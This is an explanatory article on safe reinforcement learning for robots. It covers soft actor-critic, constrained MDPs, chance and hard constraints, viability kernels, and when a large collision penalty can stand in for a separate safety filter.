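# When a learned robot controller needs a separate safety layer

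## Soft actor-critic, Markov games and the parts of a robot controller

Reinforcement learning builds a controller by trial and error. The controller acts, receives a number called the reward, and adjusts itself to increase the total reward. Engineers have used it to make four-legged robots walk, robot hands turn valves and model cars park at speed. The obvious way to discourage collisions is to subtract something from the reward each time the robot hits an obstacle. A robot trained this way may still need a second mechanism that checks each action before it reaches the motors. That depends on what the training algorithm does with the reward and how much of the penalty remains after training.

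### A robot and a wall

A wheeled robot drives along a corridor towards a wall and should stop close to it. Its computer reads the sensors and picks an acceleration ten times a second. The *state* $s$ is the information needed to predict the next moment, here the distance to the wall and the speed. The *action* $a$ is the acceleration, anywhere from −2 to +2 metres per second squared. Wheels slip and floors differ, so the same action can lead to different next states, and the transition probability $p(s' \mid s,a)$ gives the chance of each next state $s'$. The *reward* $r(s,a)$ is a number the designer chooses, for example one point per metre of progress and minus 100 for touching the wall, which also ends the run. A *policy* $\pi(a \mid s)$ gives the probability of each action in each state. The policy that does the robot's job is the *task policy*.

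With a discount factor $\gamma$ added, these parts make up a Markov decision process (MDP), the standard model of a single learner. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and action. The learner looks for the policy with the highest expected discounted reward, which As, Tirumala and colleagues (2026), in *What Matters for Simulation-to-Online Reinforcement Learning on Real Robots*, define as a sum over all future steps:

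$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_\pi\big[\,r_0 + \gamma r_1 + \gamma^2 r_2 + \cdots\big], \qquad 0 \le \gamma < 1,$$

where $r_t$ is the reward at step $t$.

The discount factor keeps the sum finite and makes later rewards count for less. With $\gamma = 0.99$, a common setting, a collision 100 steps away (ten seconds for this robot) is weighted by $0.99^{100}$, or about 0.37. Its 100-point penalty counts as about 37 points in the present decision.

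The *value function* $V^\pi(s)$ is the expected discounted reward from state $s$ onwards if the robot follows $\pi$. The *action-value function* $Q^\pi(s,a)$ is the same quantity when the robot first takes action $a$ and then follows $\pi$. Suppose the robot is half a metre from the wall, moving at 2 metres per second, and needs a metre to stop under full braking. It has lost no reward yet, but the value of this state is already close to −100 because every action leads to a crash. A penalty can teach the robot to brake in time only if learning propagates the penalty back to the values of earlier states, where braking still works.

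On real hardware, a single sensor reading seldom captures the full state. When Tuomas Haarnoja and his co-workers taught the Minitaur, a small four-legged robot, to walk, delays and foot contacts meant that one reading was not enough to predict the next, so they built the state from the current and past five observations and actions.

### Soft actor-critic, step by step

Soft actor-critic (SAC) is the typical learning algorithm for the controllers discussed here. Haarnoja, Zhou and colleagues introduced it in *Soft Actor-Critic* (2018) and revised it later that year in *Soft Actor-Critic Algorithms and Applications*, which also contains the Minitaur experiment. The *actor* is a neural network that serves as the task policy, and the *critics* are two more networks that estimate $Q$. Only the actor has to run on the finished robot.

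SAC changes the objective by adding a bonus for randomness:

$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_\pi\left[\sum_t \gamma^t \Big(r(s_t,a_t) + \alpha\,\mathcal{H}\big(\pi(\cdot \mid s_t)\big)\Big)\right], \qquad \mathcal{H}\big(\pi(\cdot \mid s)\big) = -\mathbb{E}_{a\sim\pi}\big[\log \pi(a \mid s)\big].$$

The entropy $\mathcal{H}$ measures how spread out the policy's choice of action is. It is low when the policy nearly always picks the same acceleration and high when it draws from the whole range. The temperature $\alpha$ sets how much weight entropy gets relative to reward, and as $\alpha$ goes to zero, the objective becomes the ordinary one. (The formula is slightly simplified. SAC discounts rewards but not state visitation frequencies, so the exact discounted objective is more awkward to write.) The entropy bonus makes the robot explore more widely during training and keeps the policy from settling on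 one action when several are about equally good.

Training alternates between acting and updating. Each step on the robot or in the simulator produces a record $(s,a,r,s')$ of state, action, reward and next state, which the algorithm stores in a *replay buffer* that typically holds a million records. The algorithm then draws a random batch of old records from the buffer and makes three updates.

The critics come first. For each record the algorithm draws a fresh action $a'$ from the current policy at the next state $s'$ and computes the soft Bellman target

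$$y = r + \gamma\left(\min_{i=1,2} Q_{\bar\theta_i}(s',a') - \alpha \log \pi(a' \mid s')\right).$$

It moves both critics towards $y$ by reducing the squared difference $(Q_{\theta_i}(s,a) - y)^2$. The target $y$ is the action's reward plus the discounted value of what follows, including the entropy bonus. Over many batches, the low value of a crash spreads back one step at a time, from the wall to the place where the robot should have braked. The target uses the minimum of the two critics because an actor that searches for high values will find the actions that a single critic overestimates. The bars over $\theta_i$ mark copies of the critics that move half a per cent of the way towards the current critics at each update, so the target changes more slowly than the critics being trained on it.

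When a run ends in a crash, there is no future reward, so the critic's target is the immediate reward alone. But simulators also stop runs when a timer expires, and *Bridging the Gap* (Sabatini, Li and Hutter, 2026) identifies confusing the two as one reason SAC has done badly in large simulations. If a timeout is treated as a crash, the target leaves out future reward even for a robot standing safely a metre from the wall. The paper's remedy is to store a separate flag for timeouts and compute the future value from the state just before the simulator resets.

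Next the algorithm updates the actor, by lowering

$$J_\pi = \mathbb{E}\left[\alpha \log \pi(a \mid s) - \min_{i=1,2} Q_{\theta_i}(s,a)\right],$$

where $s$ comes from the buffer and $a$ from the current policy. Because the critic is a differentiable network, the algorithm can calculate how a small change in the action would change $Q$ and adjust the actor's weights accordingly. If the policy could take any shape at all, the best one would make the probability density of each action proportional to $\exp(Q(s,a)/\alpha)$. With $\alpha = 0.2$, an action whose value is one point higher than another's is then about 148 times as likely. With $\alpha = 1$ it is only 2.7 times as likely.

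That sensitivity explains the last update, of the temperature itself. In ordinary reinforcement learning, multiplying every reward by ten leaves the best policy unchanged. In SAC with a fixed temperature it makes the policy much less random, and Haarnoja and colleagues found in their original experiments that rewards on too small a scale left the policy nearly uniform, while rewards on too large a scale made it settle early on a poor solution. The revised algorithm therefore asks the designer for a target entropy $\bar{\mathcal{H}}$ and treats it as a constraint: maximise reward, provided the policy's average entropy is at least $\bar{\mathcal{H}}$. The temperature becomes the multiplier attached to that constraint, and the algorithm adjusts it by lowering

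$$J(\alpha) = \mathbb{E}_{a\sim\pi}\left[-\alpha \log \pi(a \mid s) - \alpha \bar{\mathcal{H}}\right].$$

$\alpha$ falls when the policy is more random than the target and rises when it is less random. The usual target is an entropy of minus the number of action dimensions, so −1 for the robot in the corridor. The entropy of a continuous choice can be negative. If actions are rescaled to lie between −1 and 1, an entropy of −1 matches a uniform choice over about 18% of the range. The constraint applies to the average entropy over states, so the policy may be quite random on open floor and almost deterministic near the wall.

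It remains to say how the actor produces a random action within the motors' limits. For each state it outputs a mean $\mu(s)$ and a standard deviation $\sigma(s)$, draws a number $u$ from that normal distribution, and sets $a = \tanh(u)$. The function $\tanh$ squeezes the whole number line into the interval from −1 to 1, and a fixed scaling then turns the result into an acceleration. The squeezing changes the probabilities, so the log-density needs a correction, summed over the action's components:

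$$\log \pi(a \mid s) = \log \mathcal{N}\big(u;\, \mu(s), \sigma(s)^2\big) - \sum_j \log\big(1 - \tanh^2(u_j)\big).$$

A normal density is positive everywhere, so this *squashed Gaussian* gives every action inside the limits a positive density in every state, including hard acceleration half a metre from the wall. Training can make such an action very rare but not impossible. Engineers can remove the randomness after training by always using the mean, and Haarnoja and colleagues report that this generally earned more reward.

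The action limits are a crude safeguard. Sabatini and colleagues point out that some simulated robots have action ranges far wider than sensible movement requires, which makes an untrained SAC policy move erratically near the extremes. They derive tighter ranges from each joint's limits. These ranges restrict the command without accounting for the situation, so an acceleration of +2 is allowed whether the robot is on open floor or at the wall.

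SAC is proven to converge to the best policy in the chosen class, but only for an idealised version with a finite number of actions and exact tables of values. The proof does not cover neural networks or continuous accelerations.

### Why SAC is common, and where PPO is more so

SAC is attractive for robotics mainly because it uses experience efficiently. It is an *off-policy* algorithm, meaning it can learn from data collected with older versions of the policy. The Minitaur learned to walk on flat ground in about two hours and about 400 short runs, without any prior simulation, and could then handle a slope, wooden blocks and steps. In the same work, a three-fingered hand learned to turn a valve in three hours when given the valve's position directly. Earlier work with a different algorithm, PPO, took 7.4 hours.

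Proximal policy optimisation, or PPO, comes from Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017), in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*. It is *on-policy*: it collects a batch of experience with the current policy, performs several rounds of updates on it, and throws it away. For each action it estimates an advantage $\hat{A}$, meaning how much better the action turned out than the policy's average, and it compares the action's probability under the new policy with that under the old. Writing $\rho$ for the ratio of the two, PPO maximises

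$$\mathbb{E}\left[\min\Big(\rho\,\hat{A},\; \mathrm{clip}(\rho,\, 1-\epsilon,\, 1+\epsilon)\,\hat{A}\Big)\right],$$

with $\epsilon$ around 0.2. The clipping removes any gain from moving the ratio beyond 20% in the direction that the advantage favours, and so keeps one batch of data from changing the policy too far. PPO can include an entropy bonus, but Schulman and colleagues left it out of their tests on simulated robots.

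Throwing data away matters little when thousands of simulated robots produce more every second. *Learning Sim-to-Real Humanoid Locomotion in 15 Minutes* (2025) accordingly describes PPO as the de facto standard for policies that move from simulation to hardware, and *QTOP* (2026) calls it the most common choice across most tasks in massively parallel simulation. SAC may be catching up. Sabatini and colleagues report that SAC with their corrections matches PPO on seven legged robots, using 8,192 parallel simulations and reward functions that others had designed for PPO. Many of the robot experiments on safety still use PPO, but the difference between the algorithms matters less to the question of a safety layer than it seems to, because both raise an expected sum of rewards and produce a policy whose output a separate mechanism can check.

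SAC's efficient use of data is most useful when learning continues on the real machine, but plain SAC can lose what it learned in simulation there. As and colleagues saw this in a study of more than 100 training runs on a robot arm, a four-legged robot and a model race car that had to park quickly. The real machine reached states where the critics' estimates were too high, the actor moved towards the overrated actions, and the next batch of data came from even less familiar states. Keeping the simulation data in the buffer and updating the actor less often than the critics made learning stable. The critics' errors also matter for safety, because in SAC a collision penalty affects the actor only through the critics' estimates. If those estimates are wrong for a state, they may also misrepresent its danger.

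### Several agents: the Markov game

When a second robot comes down the corridor, the first robot's next state depends on what both robots do, and the second may be learning too. An MDP can only treat other agents as part of the environment, with fixed behaviour, as Littman (1994) observed in *Markov Games as a Framework for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*. He proposed using a wider model, the Markov game or stochastic game, which Shapley (1953) had defined four decades earlier in *Stochastic Games*. Solan and Vieille (2015), in *Stochastic games*, describe it as the first general dynamic model of a game.

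A *Markov game* with $N$ agents consists of

$$\left(\mathcal{S},\; \mathcal{A}^1,\dots,\mathcal{A}^N,\; P,\; r^1,\dots,r^N,\; \gamma\right).$$

In a Markov game, $N$ agents share a set of states $\mathcal{S}$, and each agent $i$ has its own action set $\mathcal{A}^i$. In state $s$, all agents act at once, and agent $i$ draws its action $a^i$ from its own policy $\pi^i$. The next state is $s'$ with probability $P(s' \mid s, a^1,\dots,a^N)$, and agent $i$ receives the reward $r^i(s,a^1,\dots,a^N)$. Its expected discounted reward, $J^i(\pi^1,\dots,\pi^N)$, therefore depends on every agent's policy.

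In a *cooperative* game, all agents have the same reward. For example, two warehouse robots might both be rewarded only for the total number of parcels they deliver. In a *zero-sum* game between two agents, one agent's gain is the other's loss, so $r^1 + r^2 = 0$. Most traffic lies between these cases, because two drivers both want to avoid a crash but each would like to go first.

"The best policy" has no meaning for one agent alone when the result depends on the others. The usual substitute is a *Nash equilibrium*, a set of policies $(\pi^{1*},\dots,\pi^{N*})$ in which no agent can do better by changing only its own:

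$$J^i(\pi^{i*}, \pi^{-i*}) \ge J^i(\pi^i, \pi^{-i*}) \quad \text{for every agent } i \text{ and every policy } \pi^i,$$

where $-i$ stands for all agents except $i$. An equilibrium is not a promise of safety. Suppose two robots meet in the corridor and share a reward for passing without contact. If both keep right, neither gains by switching, and the same is true if both keep left. A robot trained among right-keepers may one day meet a left-keeper, and they collide although each follows its half of an equilibrium.

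Two-player zero-sum games offer a stronger guarantee. Under standard conditions, the game has a single value, and an equilibrium policy secures at least that value for its player whatever the opponent does. This is one reason to train robots against adversaries. *Turning Safety into Competence* (Wu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) uses such a game as its test case. Two four-legged robots on a 5.2 by 3 metre field each try to reach the other's end first, and a robot loses at once if it falls, leaves the field or causes a collision. To stay zero-sum, the game needs a rule that always assigns fault to one robot. After a collision, the robot that was approaching the other faster is at fault.

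When $N = 1$, the definition reduces to an MDP. There is one action set, one reward and one policy, and the equilibrium condition requires only that no other policy achieves a higher reward. The same reduction works when all but one of several agents keep their policies fixed, because the others' behaviour can then be included in the transition probabilities. It fails once the others adapt. The lone robot and the wall are a special case of the general model, and a sound starting point because the wall does not adapt to the robot.

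### Where safety can enter

In a finished controller, sensors supply the state, the task policy proposes an action, and a simple low-level controller turns the action into motor commands. On the Minitaur, the policy chose a swing angle and an extension for each leg, and a conventional feedback controller drove the motors to match. Designers can add safety at two points in training and at one point in the finished controller.

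A *penalty* changes the reward. If $c(s,a)$ is 1 when a collision happens and 0 otherwise, the learner receives $r(s,a) - \lambda c(s,a)$ instead of $r(s,a)$, where the designer picks the weight $\lambda$. The rest of SAC is unchanged. The Minitaur's reward had penalties like this for pitching steeply and for stretching the front legs under the body, because these were the most common failures that forced someone to pick the robot up.

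A *cost budget* acts in the training objective. The reward stays as it was, the algorithm keeps a separate account of cost, and it solves

$$\max_\pi J(\pi) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathbb{E}_\pi\left[\sum_t \gamma^t c(s_t,a_t)\right] \le d.$$

The designer chooses the limit $d$ instead of the exchange rate $\lambda$. SAC already handles entropy similarly, with a required average and a multiplier that training adjusts.

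A *safety layer* acts between the policy and the motors. It takes the state and the proposed action and returns the action the robot will carry out, $\tilde a = \phi(s,a)$. *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (Oh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) calls it a safety filter and describes a process that monitors each proposed action and overrides the unsafe ones. If the task policy proposes speeding up near the wall, the layer can brake instead.

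After training, a penalty or a budget affects the controller only through the actor's weights. No part of the running controller compares the proposed acceleration with the distance to the wall, so the designer relies on the network having learned to brake in this state, as it did in others. A safety layer makes that comparison at every step, but it needs its own source of knowledge about which actions are dangerous, and that knowledge can be wrong. Whether the comparison is worth adding depends on how strict the safety requirement is.

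The literature uses terms for strictness inconsistently, "hard" most of all. In the strict sense, a *hard constraint* must hold at every step of every run, however much reward the robot loses by it. Oh and colleagues mean this when they require the probability of ever entering a failure state to be exactly zero. Schulman and colleagues, however, use "hard constraint" for a limit in PPO's predecessor on how far one update may move the policy, measured as an average over states. That limit has nothing to do with collisions, and it is hard only in the sense that the optimiser may not trade it against reward. A strictly enforced cost budget is also "hard" in this sense, even though a robot with a budget of 0.01 expected collisions per run can meet it while crashing once in every hundred runs. When a paper or supplier claims a "hard" constraint, it is therefore worth checking whether the limit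 applies to an average or to each step.

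## Writing down what the robot must not do

An engineer usually starts with a hazard in plain words, such as "the robot might hit someone", but a training algorithm or a safety layer needs a condition on costs, probabilities or states. Most such conditions are a limit on average cost, a limit on the chance that a run goes wrong, or a ban that holds at every step. Reinforcement learning optimizes an average, so it can handle a limit on average cost well, but a ban at every step calls for a mechanism that checks every step. The form of the requirement therefore largely determines whether the robot needs a safety layer.

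### Three hazards, three formulas

A motor that runs slightly too hot for a few seconds wears a little faster and does no other harm, so its owner cares about the total over many runs. Suppose the corridor robot makes ten-second runs of 100 steps. Let the cost $c(s,a)$ be 0.1 for every step with the motor above its rated temperature and 0 otherwise. The total cost of a run is then the number of seconds of overheating, and the owner can set a limit $d$ of, say, half a second on its average:

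$$\mathbb{E}_\pi\left[\sum_{t=0}^{T} c(s_t,a_t)\right] \le d,$$

where $T$ is the last step of the run. This is a cost budget without the discount. Adding the cost and the limit to a Markov decision process gives a *constrained Markov decision process*, or CMDP:

$$(\mathcal{S}, \mathcal{A}, p, r, \gamma, c, d).$$

The best policy in a CMDP earns the highest expected reward among those that stay within the limit. A CMDP may have several costs, each with its own limit. *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Wachi, Shen and Sui, 2024) compares seven ways of writing the constraint and counts a limit on the expected total cost among the most popular, because it has the same mathematical structure as the reward objective. The survey discounts the cost as well as the reward. *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Learned Non-Markovian Safety Constraints* (Low and Kumar,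 2024) does not discount the cost. This suits a limit on overheating, because a second of overheating does as much damage at the end of a run as at the start.

The definition also handles heat poorly, because the cost may depend only on the present state and action, while a motor's temperature depends on how hard it has worked for some time. If the state contains only distance and speed, no cost function can distinguish a hot motor from a cold one. The simplest remedy is to add a temperature sensor's reading to the state. Where no such reading exists, Low and Kumar train a network on stretches of past behaviour labelled safe or unsafe, which also means the designer doesn't have to assign a number to each harm. In their experiments, a policy that received only the present state could not fully comply with a requirement that depended on history.

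Dropped parcels suggest a different formula. An operator may promise that at least 199 deliveries in 200 arrive with every parcel still on board. A delivery that loses three parcels is one broken promise, although an expected count would record three drops. Let the *failure set* $\mathcal{F}$ contain the states that count as failure, here those with a parcel on the floor. The promise is then a *chance constraint*,

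$$\mathbb{P}_\pi\big(s_t \in \mathcal{F} \text{ for some } t \le T\big) \le \delta,$$

with $\delta = 0.005$. The words "for some $t$" matter, because authors also state chance constraints one step at a time. Brunke, Greeff and colleagues (2021), in *Safe Learning in Robotics*, do so in their general definition. A robot that is safe with probability 0.999 at each step sounds reliable, but over 100 steps it would fail in nearly 10% of runs if the steps were independent.

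For striking a person, the requirement may allow no failures at all:

$$\mathbb{P}_\pi\big(s_t \notin \mathcal{F} \text{ for all } t\big) = 1.$$

This is the hard constraint in the strict sense, in the form Oh and colleagues use. The designer still has to say which states belong to $\mathcal{F}$, usually by choosing a function $g(s)$ that is negative exactly there. In the corridor, $g$ can be the distance to the nearest obstacle. Choosing $g$ is harder for a humanoid. In *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Mestres, Gabbita and colleagues (2026) required a walking robot to keep its base at least 0.67 metres high, its sideways lean within about 20 degrees, its forward or backward lean within about 29 degrees, and its centre of pressure inside the area between its feet. A robot can break one of these limits without falling, so they are a cautious substitute for "do not fall".

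Brunke and colleagues rank the forms by strength, with hard constraints at the top, chance constraints below them, and penalties and expected-cost limits together at the bottom. They group the last two because both only encourage safety in any particular run.

### What a budget permits

With the same budget of 0.01 expected collisions per run, a fleet that makes 1,000 runs a day can average ten collisions a day, or 3,650 a year, and still meet the requirement. If the operator will accept only one collision a year, the budget has to be about 0.0000027 per run. With ten-second runs, the budget of 0.01 allows an average of 3.6 collisions per operating hour. By comparison, *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) cites the threshold at which commercial aviation calls a failure "extremely improbable", about one in a billion flight hours.

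Budgets in research can be looser still. *COP-Q* (Li, Zanger and colleagues, 2026) sets a cost limit of 10 per run of up to 400 steps for simulated robots that have to avoid fixed and moving hazards. If each step in a hazard adds 1 to the cost, a robot can spend one step in forty in hazards on every full-length run and stay within the limit. That is reasonable for comparing algorithms, but "satisfies the safety constraint" in such a comparison does not mean "rarely hits anything". The paper calls these tasks "soft" and uses "hard" for tasks in which an unsafe event ends the run. In its hard tasks, training maximises the sum of the reward and a bonus for staying upright, with no limit on how often the robot falls.

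A small enough budget does limit the chance of failure. The probability that at least one of several events happens is never more than the sum of their probabilities, so

$$\mathbb{P}_\pi\big(s_t \in \mathcal{F} \text{ for some } t\big) \;\le\; \sum_{t=0}^{T} \mathbb{P}_\pi(s_t \in \mathcal{F}) \;=\; \mathbb{E}_\pi\big[\text{number of steps in } \mathcal{F}\big].$$

If a run ends at the first collision, as in the corridor, the expected count equals the probability of failure. If a failure can last for many steps, the expected count may be much larger than the probability. For example, a robot that leans against a wall for 50 steps adds 50 to the count, but only one run has failed. A budget on the count is then stricter than the chance constraint it replaces, and the robot may give up reward to meet it.

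Discounting has the opposite effect. With $\gamma = 0.99$, a collision after 100 steps has a weight of 0.37, so a robot could meet a discounted budget of 0.01 while colliding in 2.7% of its runs, if all the collisions came at the end. A correction derived by Mestres and colleagues implies that a discounted budget of $\delta\gamma^T$ guarantees a failure probability of at most $\delta$. For the corridor robot with $\delta = 0.01$, that budget is 0.0037. Their humanoid makes 500 decisions in ten seconds, and with the same discount factor its budget would fall to about 0.00007. Mestres and colleagues nevertheless trained on a discounted cost, because the original chance constraint tended to stall learning. One possible reason is that a single yes-or-no signal per run gives the algorithm very little information.

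A requirement can apply at every step without being hard. One of the formulas that Wachi and colleagues compare limits the expected cost at each step, which is still an average over runs. A limit on a total can also be hard. *Safe and Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2024) gives the example of an electric car that must reach a charging station before its battery runs out. If only the average consumption has to fit the battery, the car may run flat on every hilly trip. Wachi and colleagues show how to turn a total that must never exceed its limit into a check at each step. The controller starts with the full allowance, subtracts each cost as it arises, and never takes a step whose cost exceeds what remains. For the car, the remaining charge becomes part of the state, and an empty battery on the road becomes part of the failure set.

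### Can a robot promise probability one?

Brunke and colleagues point out that a *probabilistic* requirement, or chance constraint, is the same as a *hard* constraint when it must hold with probability one. Similarly, Oh and colleagues describe their problem as a CMDP with a budget of exactly zero. Supporters and opponents of hard constraints therefore disagree about whether zero is a sensible limit to set.

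Oh and colleagues argue that any budget above zero can permit rare catastrophes in individual runs, which is unacceptable where one catastrophe is too many. *Learning Soft Constraints From Constrained Expert Demonstrations* (2022) argues, in effect, against this view, saying that designers can seldom reduce the probability of a violation to zero when outcomes are random, and that hard constraints are inadequate in such cases. This objection rules out an unconditional guarantee of safety, because wheels slip, brakes fail, and a disturbance with no upper bound can defeat any controller. But engineers often design for disturbances of unknown size within a known bound, and Oh and colleagues rely on this approach. Staying safe with probability one then means staying safe against every disturbance within the bound.

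A hard constraint therefore holds only under certain conditions, such as a minimum grip on the floor, a maximum load and a working sensor. The specification should state these conditions and limit the probability that they fail. An engineer can examine a requirement such as "zero collisions while the floor gives at least this much grip, and less grip than that in at most one run in a million", but not "zero collisions" alone.

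### Why "not in the failure set now" is too weak

If the engineer chooses a hard constraint for the wall, it must rule out more than the actions that would put the robot in the failure set at the next step. A robot can be clear of the wall but already unable to avoid hitting it, like the car Hobbs and colleagues describe that is two feet from a wall and traveling at 100 miles per hour.

The corridor robot is simple enough to calculate. In this example $d$ is the distance to the wall in metres, not a cost limit, $v$ is the speed towards the wall, and $a$ is the strength of full braking, 2 m/s². After $t$ seconds of full braking the speed is $v - at$, so the robot stops after $v/a$ seconds. By then it has travelled

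$$\int_0^{v/a} (v - at)\,dt = \frac{v^2}{a} - \frac{v^2}{2a} = \frac{v^2}{2a}.$$

At 2 m/s the robot needs $4/4 = 1$ metre to stop. If it is 0.8 metres from the wall, it has not yet failed but cannot avoid failing. Full braking reduces $v^2$ from 4 to $4 - 2 \times 2 \times 0.8 = 0.8$, so the robot hits the wall at about 0.9 m/s, a little over half a second later. A check that looks one step ahead would approve five more braking actions and detect the problem only at the sixth decision, when every available action leads into the wall.

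The requirement that does work concerns the future as well as the present. The *viability kernel* is the set of states from which some way of acting avoids failure for ever:

$$\mathcal{V} = \{\, s : \text{some policy gives } s_t \notin \mathcal{F} \text{ for all } t \ge 0 \text{ when } s_0 = s \,\}.$$

*Safe Value Functions* (Massiani, Heim and colleagues, 2021) defines the largest safe set as all the states from which a robot can avoid failure indefinitely. A robot that leaves this set will fail within a finite time whatever it does. The definition assumes that each action has one definite result. When results are random, Oh and colleagues require every possible next state, however unlikely, to lie in the set.

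For a robot moving towards the wall, and counting a stop exactly at the wall as safe, the viability kernel is

$$d \ge \frac{v^2}{2a}.$$

If the inequality holds, the robot can stop in time and stay stopped. Otherwise, no other action helps, because the robot would travel farther if it braked less hard. The robot needs a quarter of a metre to stop from 1 m/s, one metre from 2 m/s and four metres from 4 m/s. A fixed safety distance would therefore be too long for a slow robot or too short for a fast one.

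A delay makes the kernel smaller. If the brakes respond 0.1 seconds after the command and the robot keeps its speed until then, it covers another $0.1v$ metres:

$$d \ge 0.1\,v + \frac{v^2}{2a}.$$

At 2 m/s, the delay increases the stopping distance from 1 metre to 1.2. If the motors spend the delay carrying out an earlier command to accelerate at 2 m/s², the robot travels 0.21 metres and reaches 2.2 m/s. It then needs another 1.21 metres to stop, for a total of 1.42. The state should therefore include the last command, because two robots at the same place and speed may differ in whether they can still stop. Grip matters even more, because if a wet floor halves the braking to 1 m/s², the robot needs 2 metres to stop even without any delay.

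Few robots are simple enough for this calculation to be done by hand. Derajić (2026), in *Learning Reachability-Based Safety Representations for Real-Time Robot Navigation*, notes that speed, orientation and the motion of nearby objects can all make a collision unavoidable while the robot is still clear of the obstacle. He writes the safety of a state as the measured distance minus a correction for the robot's dynamics. In the corridor, this gives $d - v^2/(2a)$. For more complicated robots, he trains a neural network to supply the correction, because an exact calculation takes too long to repeat each time the robot observes new surroundings. Because the correction is never negative, an error in the network can make the estimated stopping distance wrong but cannot make the inside of a represented obstacle count as safe.

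### Sorting the hazards

Most robots have several hazards, and the requirement for each can take a different form. The choice depends first on whether a single violation can be undone. *A Review On Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Lyapunov and Barrier Functions* (2025) recommends hard constraints where one violation is catastrophic, as in a car crash, and soft constraints where the system can recover, as from slight speeding. It also warns that hard constraints require an accurate model and some tolerance for cautious behaviour. Whether the robot can recover may depend on its state. Exceeding the speed limit by 0.2 m/s does no harm on open floor, but one metre from the wall it may take the robot out of the viability kernel.

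It also matters who bears the harm. An owner who accepts faster motor wear for quicker deliveries pays for the wear and gets the benefit, but a passer-by whom the robot hits never agreed to the risk. *Safety with Agency* (2025) treats the failure set as part of the robot's operational design domain, the stated conditions under which it must work safely, and describes that domain as a kind of social contract between the operator, the public and policymakers. On that view, the engineer should not choose the failure set alone when other people bear the risk.

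The right form for a safety requirement depends on whether good runs can make up for a bad one. A limit on the average suits motor wear, because a cool run can offset a warm one, but temperatures high enough to destroy the motor in a single run need a separate, stricter limit. An operator can compensate a customer for a broken parcel and cares how many deliveries fail, which points to a chance constraint. Hitting a person can't be offset by runs in which nobody was hit, so that requirement needs a hard limit at each step. If the robot learns among people, it also matters whether the requirement applies during training. Wachi and colleagues note that algorithms for cumulative costs usually aim to be safe once training has finished, whereas those for hard limits at each step usually try to guarantee safety during training as well.

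Finally, the robot must sense the hazard in time. Suppose a box is hidden behind a corner until the robot is half a metre away. With the 0.1-second delay and full braking, the robot can stop in that distance only if its speed is at most about 1.2 m/s. If it comes round the corner at 2 m/s, a check on the distance to visible obstacles cannot stop it in time. Either the hard constraint on collisions must include a speed limit before the corner, or the robot needs a sensor that can detect obstacles round it.

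## Trying a reward penalty first

A rule that the corridor robot must never hit the wall does not by itself require a safety layer. The engineer can first subtract a large penalty from the reward each time the robot hits the wall, and train as before. This needs no new algorithm, no model of the brakes and no extra software on the finished robot. The policy can also learn to adjust its whole approach to the wall to avoid the penalty. But it is hard to know how large the penalty has to be, or whether any penalty is large enough.

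### When a finite penalty is enough

The best case for penalties is a theorem in *Safe Value Functions*, by Massiani and colleagues. It assumes that each action has one definite result and that a robot outside the viability kernel fails within $T$ steps whatever it does. There is then a finite threshold $p^*$ such that, if the penalty $p$ for failure is above it, every optimal controller avoids failure from every state in the viability kernel and earns as much reward as any safe controller can. Such a penalty achieves everything that a hard constraint would, and a larger one does no harm because a robot that never fails never incurs it.

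The threshold comes from comparing two choices at the edge of the kernel. Suppose the robot takes an action that makes failure inevitable. At best it earns $R_{\text{leave}}$ for that action and $R_{\text{doomed}}$ at every step until it fails, and it puts off the penalty for $T$ steps. If it stays in the kernel instead, it earns at least $R_{\text{stay}}$ now and $V_{\min}$ afterwards. Leaving is always the worse choice if

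$$R_{\text{leave}} + \gamma\left[R_{\text{doomed}}\,\frac{1-\gamma^{T+1}}{1-\gamma} - p\,\gamma^{T}\right] < R_{\text{stay}} + \gamma V_{\min}.$$

Solving for $p$ gives the threshold:

$$p^* = \left[R_{\text{doomed}}\,\frac{1-\gamma^{T+1}}{1-\gamma} + \frac{R_{\text{leave}} - R_{\text{stay}}}{\gamma} - V_{\min}\right]\frac{1}{\gamma^{T}}.$$

$R_{\text{doomed}}$ is the highest reward available in any state outside the kernel. The fraction beside it sums the discount factors over $T+1$ steps, so the product is the most reward a doomed robot can collect before the end. $R_{\text{leave}}$ is the highest reward for an action that does not lead into the kernel, and $R_{\text{stay}}$ is the lowest for one that does. Their difference is what the robot can gain in the step when it leaves. $V_{\min}$ is the lowest value of any state in the kernel under the best safe controller. The last factor makes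 up for the discount on a penalty that arrives $T$ steps later.

Take rewards between 0 and 1, a lowest safe value of 0 and $T = 50$. With a discount factor of 0.99, the bracket comes to 41.1 and $\gamma^{50}$ is 0.605, so the threshold is about 68. With a discount factor of 0.9, the doomed robot can gain only 11.1, but $\gamma^{50}$ is 0.00515 and the threshold rises to about 2,150. Every extra step between the fatal action and the failure multiplies the last factor by $1/\gamma$, so the required penalty grows exponentially with $T$:

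| Longest time to failure | Threshold at $\gamma = 0.99$ | Threshold at $\gamma = 0.9$ |
|---|---|---|
| 10 steps | 13 | 23 |
| 50 steps | 68 | 2,150 |
| 100 steps | 177 | 418,000 |

The corridor robot is an easy case. If its top speed is 2 m/s, it stops within a second under full braking, so a robot that can no longer avoid the wall hits it within ten steps. At one point per metre, it earns at most 0.2 points a step. With $\gamma = 0.99$, the theorem's threshold is about 2.5, and the penalty of 100 used earlier is forty times that. A penalty would be enough for a robot with good brakes on a predictable floor if the learning problem were solved exactly.

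The bound on the time to failure is less restrictive than it may seem. Massiani and colleagues mention a common simplified model of walking in which some falls are unavoidable but take infinitely many steps. They consider this a flaw in the model near the edge of its viability kernel, since real robots that are bound to fall do so quickly.

### How the rest of the reward changes the threshold

The required penalty also depends on what else the designer rewards. Massiani and colleagues computed it for a simulated satellite that has to hold a fixed height with a small thruster and fails if it comes too low or drifts out of radio range. When the satellite earned a reward only for resting at the right height, any penalty above zero was enough, because a doomed satellite could not earn anything. When it earned one point per step for being near that height at any speed, the penalty had to reach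 111, because a satellite passing through much too fast still earned points. A third reward subtracted points for moving fast and for using the thruster. It required a penalty of at least 136, because some safe states would otherwise lose more points than failing.

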